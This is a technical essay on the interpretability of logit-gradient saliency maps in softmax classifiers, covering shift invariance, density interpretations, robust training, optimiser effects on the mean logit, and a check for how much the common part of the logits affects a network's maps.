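Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. The first had no extra penalty, and the second used score matching. The third did the opposite of score matching, raising $h$ up to a limit of 1,000 to make the implied density worse. The fourth penalized only the squared length of the gradient.

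To judge the implied densities, they generated pictures of each class by activation maximisation, starting from random inputs, and ran a separately trained classifier on them. The sample score in the table is this classifier's accuracy, which measures how recognisable the pictures are but not how varied they are.

| Training | Accuracy on real pictures | Sample score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
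| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

None of the samples looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks were smoother. The logit-gradient maps of these two networks also looked most like the objects in the pictures, while the network trained with the opposite of score matching had the noisiest maps. Both results are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

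The ordinary network fits the hypothesis less well. Srinivas and Fleuret added random noise $\eta$ to real pictures and computed the ratio of the noisy picture's implied density to the original's, $\exp(f_i(x + \eta) - f_i(x))$. The ordinary network gave noisy pictures a higher density than real ones. The hypothesis was meant to explain the gradients of this kind of network, but the network's implied density seems a poor model of real pictures. The steepness of the logit may account for part of the result, because the average ratio exceeds one even for a linear logit and grows with the length of its gradient.

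The gradient-norm result is also awkward, because that penalty doesn't fit a density to anything. The penalty is lowest when the logit is flat around each training picture, which implies that all pictures near a real one are equally common. A network could reach this solution without changing any class probability, by adding the same function to every logit so that the correct class's logit becomes flat around each training picture. The trained network's lower accuracy shows that it changed in other ways too. Srinivas and Fleuret call the network's high sample score surprising and leave the explanation to future work.

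This finding may not be stable. Their appendix reports results for score matching with 20 combinations of $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The best sample score was 85.64%, above the gradient-norm network's, with an accuracy of 75.37%. But the score fell to 63.96% when $\mu$ was ten times smaller and to 68.94% when it was ten times larger, and 7 of the 20 combinations scored below the ordinary network. Differences of 10 or 20 points between single training runs therefore can't show which penalty fits the data better.

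Every penalty also changes how smooth the logits are. Score matching and the gradient-norm penalty both discourage steep logits, and raising $h$ encourages sharp upward curvature. Smoother functions have less noisy gradients, whether or not they resemble a data density. The experiment varies smoothness and the fit of the density together, so it can't show which improved the maps.

### Borrowing another network's gradients

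Srinivas and Fleuret also ran two deletion tests on the pixels with the smallest gradients. They scored these tests by accuracy, as they recommend, rather than by the change in a logit.

When they tested each network with its own gradients, the score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best, and the network trained with the opposite of score matching did worst. But the best two might just tolerate damaged pictures better. In the other test, they used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to delete, but always measured the accuracy of the ordinary network. The ranking was similar, and the gradients of the score-matched and gradient-norm networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-10.

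Using one network for every measurement removes the effect of robustness. But if another network's gradients explain a classifier better than the classifier's own gradients do, the test may be measuring something that isn't specific to the classifier, such as the position of the object. Deleting background pixels seldom changes the predicted class, so any map that outlines objects well could score highly, even one made without a classifier. This would fit Srinivas and Fleuret's view that logit-gradients reflect a model of the data, but it makes the test weak evidence that better densities give better explanations of a particular network's decisions.

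### Robustness off the data surface

Several groups had noticed that *adversarially trained* networks, which learn from pictures altered to raise their loss, have particularly clear gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that score matching might have a similar effect. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) later proposed a different explanation, that a gradient looks meaningful when the network is less sensitive to changes that lead off the surface of real pictures than to changes along it.

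They prove that these two kinds of sensitivity determine how much of the gradient points along the surface. For a small change $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla_x f \cdot u$, so if random changes off the surface have little effect, the off-surface part of the gradient must be small. Their theorem makes this exact as the noise shrinks to zero, so it is closer to a restatement of the gradient's alignment with the surface than to an explanation of its cause. It is harder to explain why robust training should reduce sensitivity off the surface in particular.

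They argue informally that a penalty on the whole gradient can shrink it freely except along the surface. The network needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell real pictures of different classes apart, but it can lose sensitivity in other directions without increasing its training loss. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof.

They also distinguish between the *signal* in a picture, which carries information about the class, and the *distractor*, which doesn't. For the best possible classifier, Bayes' rule gives

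$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j).$$

Suppose the animal in a picture depends on the class, but the background is independent of both the animal and the class. The background then contributes the same term to every $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$. This term cancels, just as a common function does, so the gradient highlights only the animal.

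The two accounts conflict here. Srinivas and colleagues' argument concerns the gradient of the log-probability. On the density reading, the logit-gradient is $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid i)$, which still contains the background term, so the logit-gradients of a network with a perfect density model would also point towards more typical grass and sky. Improving the density could therefore make the maps look more like photographs while making them a worse guide to what separates the classes.

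Srinivas and colleagues' experiments test the density reading more directly than they test their own theorem. They trained ResNet-18 networks with several robustness methods and compared the logit-gradients with density gradients estimated by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The match, scored by perceptual similarity, was closest at intermediate levels of robustness. The logit-gradients were noisy in networks with too little robust training. Too much robust training made the networks also insensitive to changes along the surface, and both the match and the accuracy declined.

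For CIFAR-10, the paper's main-text results use the sum of the logit-gradients of all ten classes. Adding $g$ to every logit changes this sum by $10\nabla_x g$ but leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities don't determine the sum. The sum also differs from the gradient of the implied $\log p(x)$, which weights each class's logit-gradient by that class's probability. The paper reports the same pattern for the gradient of a single class. Moderately robust networks seem to have logit-gradients that resemble real density gradients, as Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis requires, but the experiments don't show that the resemblance lies in the part that the class probabilities determine.

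A separate experiment, closer to the theorem, used images of handwritten digits with the letter "A" placed above or below them. The letter was a distractor, since it carried no information about the class. Noise was added to either the letter or the digit. Even the ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network. The distinction between signal and distractor can fail when there are many varied classes, because the background may also help to predict the class, and then no part of the picture is purely a distractor.

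### Clear gradients without the density part

Loss-gradients can also look like images, which is evidence that image-like gradients don't come only from the implied density, because $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ cancels in the loss-gradient. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet classifier with a penalty on the size of its loss-gradient, which doesn't change when the same function of $x$ is added to every logit. The resulting loss-gradients closely resembled the input images and concentrated on edges, as did those of adversarially trained networks, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise.

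Smoothness also mattered here. The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, but it worked almost as well as adversarial training after Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with a smooth function. This shows that clear gradients don't require a density-like component in the logits, though logits may still have one.

There is some evidence that the free part contains image structure too. In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) generated pictures of ships from a robust network, once by lowering the loss and once by raising the logit, and the pictures made by raising the logit looked better. They write the loss as the energy of the input with its class, $-f_i$, minus the energy of the input alone, $-S$. They suggest that the energy of the input alone adds noise because training doesn't optimise it well,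 and that using the logit avoids this noise.

Splitting the logit-gradient suggests another interpretation. Lowering the loss follows $\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x)$, and using the logit instead adds $\nabla_x \log p(x)$. If the pictures improved, this added term, which the softmax classifier does not determine, was probably helping to make them look real in this network. The comparison consists of a few pictures judged by eye, so it is only suggestive.

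*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) explains another property of robust networks' maps, that many pixels have almost no gradient, without assuming that the network models a density. It studies a close relative of adversarial training in two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. As the amount of data and the width of the network grow and the penalties shrink at suitable rates, training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances low complexity against a small gradient. If the attack may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the size of the gradient is measured as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Penalising this sum tends to make many entries zero, as the same penalty on coefficients does in linear regression.

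Their experiments on larger networks agree with the theory. Training against attacks that limit the change to each pixel made gradients sparser as that limit was raised, but training against attacks that limit the total length of the change did not make them sparser by one standard measure. The form of the attack therefore affects the maps, which we wouldn't expect from a density account. The proof covers only networks with a single output, where there is no common function, and a sparse map need not look like the object.

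Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested the effect of fitting a density more directly. They used the joint training of Grathwohl and colleagues and varied the weight on the density from 0 (pure classification) to 1 (pure density modelling). They compared the networks' maps with maps of the regions people marked as useful for recognising objects. Agreement was highest at a weight of 0.3.

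A moderate amount of density training thus improved the maps, as Srinivas and Fleuret would predict, but more made them worse. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people mark the features that separate categories, which depend on $p(i \mid x)$ more than on $p(x)$. The experiment is an imperfect test of logit-gradients, because the ImageNet networks worked on a compressed version of each picture and a separate decoder had to convert the maps back to pixels. Agreement with people also doesn't show that a map reflects what the network uses.

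Robust networks may still be far from modelling natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The overlap was about what chance would give for ordinary networks, and only slightly greater for the most robust ones. These directions describe whole sets of images, so a gradient at one image could still point along the surface. But the small overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network learns the overall shape of the data through robust training.

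Adversarial training doesn't remove the freedom in the logits either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites Srinivas and Fleuret as a reason to guide an image generator with a robust classifier, and argues that the classifier's gradients resist arbitrary manipulation because the attacks used in training depend on them. But those attacks follow the loss-gradient, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves them unchanged while altering the logit-gradients as much as in an ordinary network. Robust training does limit small, rapid fluctuations in the loss, which is the relevant protection when the generator supplies $\nabla_x \log p(x)$ and the classifier only has to supply $\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x)$.

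## Whether a single logit-gradient is meaningless in a trained network

Anyone can add a function of the input to all of a network's logits without changing a prediction, but ordinary training may never do so. The algebra of the softmax therefore does not settle whether the logit-gradients of trained networks are meaningless. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. An explanation of a classifier's predictions should depend only on its class probabilities.
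2. The gradient of a single logit also depends on the function common to all the logits.
3. If something can vary freely without changing the probabilities, it holds no information about how an actual network classifies.

The premise about the gradient follows from shift invariance. The other two are open to dispute.

### What an explanation should depend on

Sundararajan and colleagues require that networks with equal outputs get equal maps, however different the networks are inside. This requirement, which they call *implementation invariance*, is a version of the premise about explanations. Logit-gradients violate it if the outputs are the probabilities, and satisfy it if the outputs are the logits.

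The axiom therefore doesn't determine which output to explain, because that depends on the question. Someone who asks why the classifier chose "cat" is asking about its prediction, which stays the same when the same function is added to every logit. If an explanation changes when that function is added, it includes something that has no effect on the choice.

The answer changes if a system uses the logits directly. Suppose it rejects any picture whose largest logit is below 5. Adding the same function to every logit changes which pictures it rejects, so its output depends on the logits themselves, and the gradient of the largest logit helps explain a rejection. That gradient still doesn't explain why the system ranks one class above another.

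The argument does not apply to networks that use a separate sigmoid for each class so that they can assign several labels to one picture. In these networks, each class's probability determines its logit.

### Logits as real quantities

One objection is that some people want to explain the network's computation, not only its predictions. The network does compute each logit, just as Ann has an actual height. In the VGG19 that Lerma and Lucas altered, the corner of the picture did raise the logit for "dog", and a map that highlights the corner correctly shows this.

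This is a reason to use the gradient to find what raises a particular logit, and researchers routinely ask the same about individual units inside a network. But the corner raised every other logit by the same amount, so the gradient does not explain why the network predicted "dog".

We also can't single out the raw logit on the grounds that the computer calculates it. The computer usually also calculates the logits minus their maximum, as a step in the softmax, and the log-probabilities, when it evaluates the loss. These three quantities have different gradients.

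Rounding error is better evidence that the common part of the logits matters in actual computation. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats an example with eleven classes, one with a logit of 128.5 and ten with 128. The first class should have a probability of 0.142. But bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only whole numbers between 128 and 256, so it rounds 128.5 to 128, and the probability becomes 0.091. If we had subtracted 128 from every logit before rounding, the logits would be 0.5 and 0, which bfloat16 represents exactly.

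Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* that this kind of error built up until training failed. They trained language models with 28 million parameters on 16 billion tokens, using an unusually high learning rate to provoke instability. The logits grew regardless of the number format. Models that used bfloat16 throughout the last layer failed first, those that kept a 32-bit copy of that layer's weights failed later, and those that computed the layer in 32 bits remained stable in all five runs.

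On a real computer, then, the part common to all the logits can affect the probabilities through rounding. The gradient of a single logit still doesn't explain a prediction, because backpropagation ignores rounding and the gradient doesn't measure how much precision is lost when the logit is large.

### What gradient descent does to the mean logit

The gradient of a single logit is the sum of the gradient of the centred logit, which the probabilities determine, and the gradient of a function common to all the logits. A common function that can vary freely carries no information about the choice of class, but if training keeps its gradient small, the sum is still informative.

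In most classifiers the last layer is linear, $f_i(x) = w_i \cdot a(x) + b_i$. Averaging over the classes gives

$$\bar f(x) = \bar w \cdot a(x) + \bar b,$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the class weight rows and $\bar b$ the mean of the biases. However complicated the earlier layers are, the mean logit depends on the input only through $\bar w \cdot a(x)$. If the mean row is zero, the mean logit is constant, and every logit-gradient equals the gradient of the centred logit.

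The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to row $i$ is $(p_i - y_i)\,a$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Summing over the classes gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{C} (p_i - y_i)\, a = (1 - 1)\, a = 0.$$

The same is true of an average over many training examples, so each step of gradient descent changes the individual rows but not their mean.

In the three-class example, the rows are $(2, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and the probabilities at $a = (1, 1)$ are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If class 1 is correct, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the rows to $(2.156, 0.156)$, $(-0.114, -0.114)$ and $(-1.042, -0.042)$. The rows sum to $(1, 0)$ before and after the step. If we had started with $5x_2 - 2x_1$ added to every logit, the step would have been the same, and the added function would have stayed in the network.

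*Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule from the shift invariance of the softmax. The paper compares it to Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conserved quantities. The rule also holds for optimisers with momentum, because their steps are weighted sums of past gradients, each of which sums to zero over the classes.

Step size doesn't matter either, because the mean row is linear in the weights. Finite steps do break some other conservation laws, including the balance between the sizes of neighbouring layers, which involves squares of the weights. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) study that balance in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*.

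### Weight decay and the starting value

Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, the mean row after $n$ steps of plain gradient descent is

$$\bar w_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n\, \bar w_0 \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}\, \bar w_0.$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.005, the mean of the last layer's rows halves about every 1,390 steps. Weight decay thus removes the effect of adding the same function to every logit through those rows, which the cross-entropy loss alone can't do.

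To test the formula, Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, for 100 epochs and recorded the sum of each column of the last layer's weights. The sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly and fell faster with stronger weight decay. With very strong momentum added, they overshot zero and oscillated, also as predicted. The formula doesn't depend on the images or labels, so the mean row that remains after training reflects the random starting weights and the amount of decay.

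Even without weight decay, the mean row starts small when there are many classes. If the $C$ rows are independent random vectors of typical length $r$ that average to zero, the cross terms in the squared length of their mean cancel on average, which leaves

$$\lVert \bar w_0 \rVert \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{C^2}\, C r^2} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{C}}.$$

For 1,000 classes this is about 3% of a typical row, and for 10 classes about 32%. A logit-gradient from a small classifier trained without weight decay may therefore contain a sizeable common part.

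Weight decay also favours the centred logits. Among last layers that differ only by a vector $c$ added to every row, the sum of the squared weights is smallest when $c = -\bar w$. As a side effect, the logit-gradients of such networks have a definite meaning, because each compares a class with the average of all the classes.

### Grad-CAM maps in ordinary ImageNet networks

In the part of their work that involves no manipulation, Piland and colleagues tested this on four ImageNet classifiers, using five validation images per class, 5,000 in all. For each image they made a Grad-CAM map of the logit and one of each contrast, scaled every map to run from 0 to 1, and computed the mean squared difference between each contrast map and the logit map.

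| Contrast | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the mean of the rivals | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| With the strongest rival | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Log-odds | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.006 |

A mean squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3% of the scale, and 0.094 to about 31%. So subtracting the rivals' mean hardly changes the maps, but subtracting the strongest rival changes them a lot.

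After scaling, the mean contrast gives the same map as the centred logit. In ResNet-50, the last layer acts directly on the channel averages, so Grad-CAM's channel weights are proportional to the class's row in that layer. Switching from the logit to the mean contrast therefore subtracts the mean row from the class's row, up to scale. We would expect this result if the mean row is close to zero.

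The evidence is indirect, because nobody reported the mean rows. Scaling each map separately could also hide a common part, such as a constant added to an all-positive map, but this is unlikely across 5,000 images and four architectures.

The small differences in the table are evidence against the claim that logit maps of ordinary image classifiers are arbitrary, but the large differences limit how useful these maps are. A map that compares "tabby cat" with the average of 1,000 classes, most of which are not animals, can highlight the whole cat and reveal little about why the network did not predict "Egyptian cat". Comparison with the average may also explain why the logit maps for two similar birds look so alike. The two species share features that most other classes lack, so their maps can agree even when no function is common to all the logits.

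ConvNeXt's log-odds maps are much closer to its logit maps than the other networks' log-odds maps are to theirs. This would happen if ConvNeXt spread the probability outside the top class across many classes, because the log-odds contrast would then approach the mean contrast.

### A small scaling factor or a small mean

Eriksson and colleagues saw the same resemblance in a VGG-16 trained on 200 bird species. They found the logit maps and the mean-contrast maps extremely similar, and attributed this to the "tiny scaling factor" applied to the other classes, which is 1/199 here.

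The factor 1/199 can't explain this by itself, because it multiplies a sum of 199 gradients. Suppose every logit contained the term $5x_2$. This term would add $199 \times 5 = 995$ to the sum of the other classes' derivatives with respect to $x_2$, and multiplying by 1/199 would give 5 again. Subtracting that from the class's own derivative would remove the term's entire contribution. The subtracted part is small only if the other gradients largely cancel one another, which a small mean row implies.

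Their training details fit this explanation. They used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each small batch of images, with momentum and weight decay, so the conservation rule applies. Weight decay can't have contributed much. With a learning rate of 0.001, momentum of 0.9 and a decay strength of 0.0005, it shrinks the mean row by about 0.0005% per step. Training on 5,994 images in batches of 128 for 200 epochs takes about 9,400 steps, enough to shrink the mean row by about 5%. The mean row is more likely small because it started small. A new last layer with 200 independent random rows has a mean row about 7% as long as a typical row, and training would have kept it about that long while the differences between the rows grew.

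### The implied density of a centred network

A mean row near zero also affects the density reading of the logits, on which $S(x)$, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, is the log density of the picture up to a constant. Averaging $\log p_j = f_j - S$ over the classes, with logits that sum to zero, gives

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} \log p_j(x).$$

The class probabilities therefore also determine the implied density. It is lowest where all classes are equally probable and high where many classes have very low probabilities. With ten classes, $S$ is 2.30 if each class has a probability of 0.1, and 6.12 if one has 0.99 and the others share the rest equally.

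In a centred classifier, the "density" therefore measures how unevenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. It may still correlate with how typical a picture is, but it can't be a separate model of the data stored in the free part of the logits. By contrast, the score-matching penalty of Srinivas and Fleuret acts on a logit directly. Its gradients need not sum to zero over the classes, so it can build up a common part of the logits that the class probabilities do not determine.

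### Adam and language models

Language models are usually trained with Adam, which divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This division breaks the conservation rule. Suppose the averaged gradients of three classes in one column of the last layer are $-0.3$, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero, and their typical sizes are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Dividing gives $-0.5$, 0.5 and 1, which add up to 1, so the mean row moves.

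Tanaka and Kunin (2021) describe the general reason in *Noether's Learning Dynamics*. Each step of an optimiser balances lowering the loss against the distance it moves the weights, and optimisers measure that distance differently. With Euclidean distance, a shift symmetry of the loss keeps the corresponding sum of weights constant. Other measures can add a term that changes the sum.

*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) analyzes Adam's effect on a language model's last layer, where each vocabulary token has its own row. Some tokens are thousands of times as common as others, and the squared gradients Adam tracks for a token are roughly proportional to its frequency. Adam therefore enlarges the steps for rare tokens. A rare token is almost never the correct answer, so most of its steps push its row away from the current hidden state, and these enlarged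 steps move the mean row in the same direction.

Their remedy, Coupled Adam, averages the squared gradient sizes over the vocabulary, so every row's step has the same scale and the sum stays at zero. The table gives the length of the mean row after training, as a fraction of the average row length.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Adam | Coupled Adam | Gradient descent with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
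| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 125 million | 10 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.43 | 0.09 | not tested |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.41 | 0.14 | not tested |

The mean row isn't exactly zero in the last two columns, probably because these models also use the same weights to embed their input, and the gradients from that use need not cancel.

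With Adam, the common part is substantial. If all rows were equally long, a ratio of 0.82 would mean that the shared mean accounts for two thirds of each row's squared length. The gradient of a single token's logit can then consist largely of a part that is the same for all 50,000 tokens. This part does not seem to help the model predict, since the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens had a slightly higher test loss with Adam (3.03) than with Coupled Adam (2.97).

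The optimiser alone doesn't determine whether the logit and mean-contrast maps differ. ConvNeXt's usual training recipe also uses a version of Adam, yet its maps were nearly identical. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of pictures per class, so Adam's steps probably differ much less between rows, and strong weight decay counteracts any remaining drift.

### Training methods that set a convention

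Because large logits cause rounding errors, many language model developers limit the common part during training. The most common method is the *z-loss*, introduced with Google's PaLM model in 2022. It adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell_i(x) + \lambda\, S(x)^2,$$

usually with $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The derivative of the penalty with respect to logit $j$ is $2\lambda S p_j$, and over all the logits these derivatives add up to $2\lambda S$. The penalty therefore pushes the logits up or down together until $S$ is zero. A small $\lambda$ can be enough, because the cross-entropy loss offers no resistance to a common shift.

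When $S(x) = 0$, every logit equals its log-probability. The z-loss thus favours the log-probability convention, in which the mean logit is at most $-\log C$ rather than zero. For a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, this bound is $-10.8$. Stollenwerk and colleagues found negative mean logits in models trained with the z-loss.

They list the open language models OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 among the models that use it. According to Chen and colleagues, the latest recipe of Marin, another open project, also includes it, and Marin's results become substantially worse without it.

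Stollenwerk and colleagues instead propose *output embedding centring*, which subtracts the mean row from every row after each training step. This changes neither the probabilities nor the gradients that reach the rest of the network. A softer version penalises the squared length of the mean row. In tests on models with 16 to 221 million parameters and seven learning rates, both versions made training more stable than the z-loss did. Chen and colleagues avoid the drift by training the last layer with gradient descent and momentum, while keeping Adam for the other layers.

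These methods give a single logit-gradient different meanings. With exact centring, it is the gradient of the centred logit. With a z-loss that kept $S$ at zero everywhere, it would be the gradient of the log-probability. For class 2 in the three-class example, these two gradients had opposite signs at $x_1 = -1$. In practice the z-loss only keeps $S$ close to zero, and the gradient of $S$ may still be large.

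Gemma 2 uses another method, soft-capping, which replaces each logit $f$ by $30\tanh(f/30)$, a limit like the one in Gemma 4. Adding the same constant to every logit before the cap changes the probabilities, so the cross-entropy loss discourages some shifts. The cap limits the logits' size but does not set their sum or $S$ to zero.

### Checking a particular network

Anyone with access to a network's weights can find out how much the common part affects its maps:

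1. Subtract the mean row from every row of the last layer, and the mean bias from every bias.
2. Confirm that the probabilities stay the same, apart from rounding.
3. Compute the logit's map again and compare it with the original, before any ReLU or rescaling.

If the map stays the same, it was already a map of the centred logit. If it changes, the original contained something that the class probabilities do not determine. In the cat, dog and car classifier, the rows are $(0.5, 1.5)$, $(-0.5, 1.5)$ and $(0, 0)$, with mean $(0, 1)$. Subtracting this mean changes the gradient for "cat" from $(0.5, 1.5)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Fur looked three times as important as ears before the subtraction and looks equally important after it, so this classifier's logit map fails the check.

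Comparing the lengths of the rows is quicker but less reliable. ReLU activations are never negative, so a short mean row whose entries mostly have the same sign can contribute more to a map than its length suggests.

The check also detects the kind of tampering that Gairola and colleagues demonstrated, in which adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix drastically changed the explanations. It would miss a function added to every logit without passing through those weights, such as the one introduced by the extra connection in the altered VGG19. Subtracting the mean of all the logits from the class's logit before differentiating covers that case and leaves the weights unchanged.

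Many language models use the same matrix for their input and output embeddings. Subtracting the mean row from this shared matrix would change the input embeddings, and therefore the predictions, so the output layer first needs its own copy. In a model with soft-capping, the mean has to be subtracted from the capped logits instead, because centring the rows of the matrix would change the predictions.
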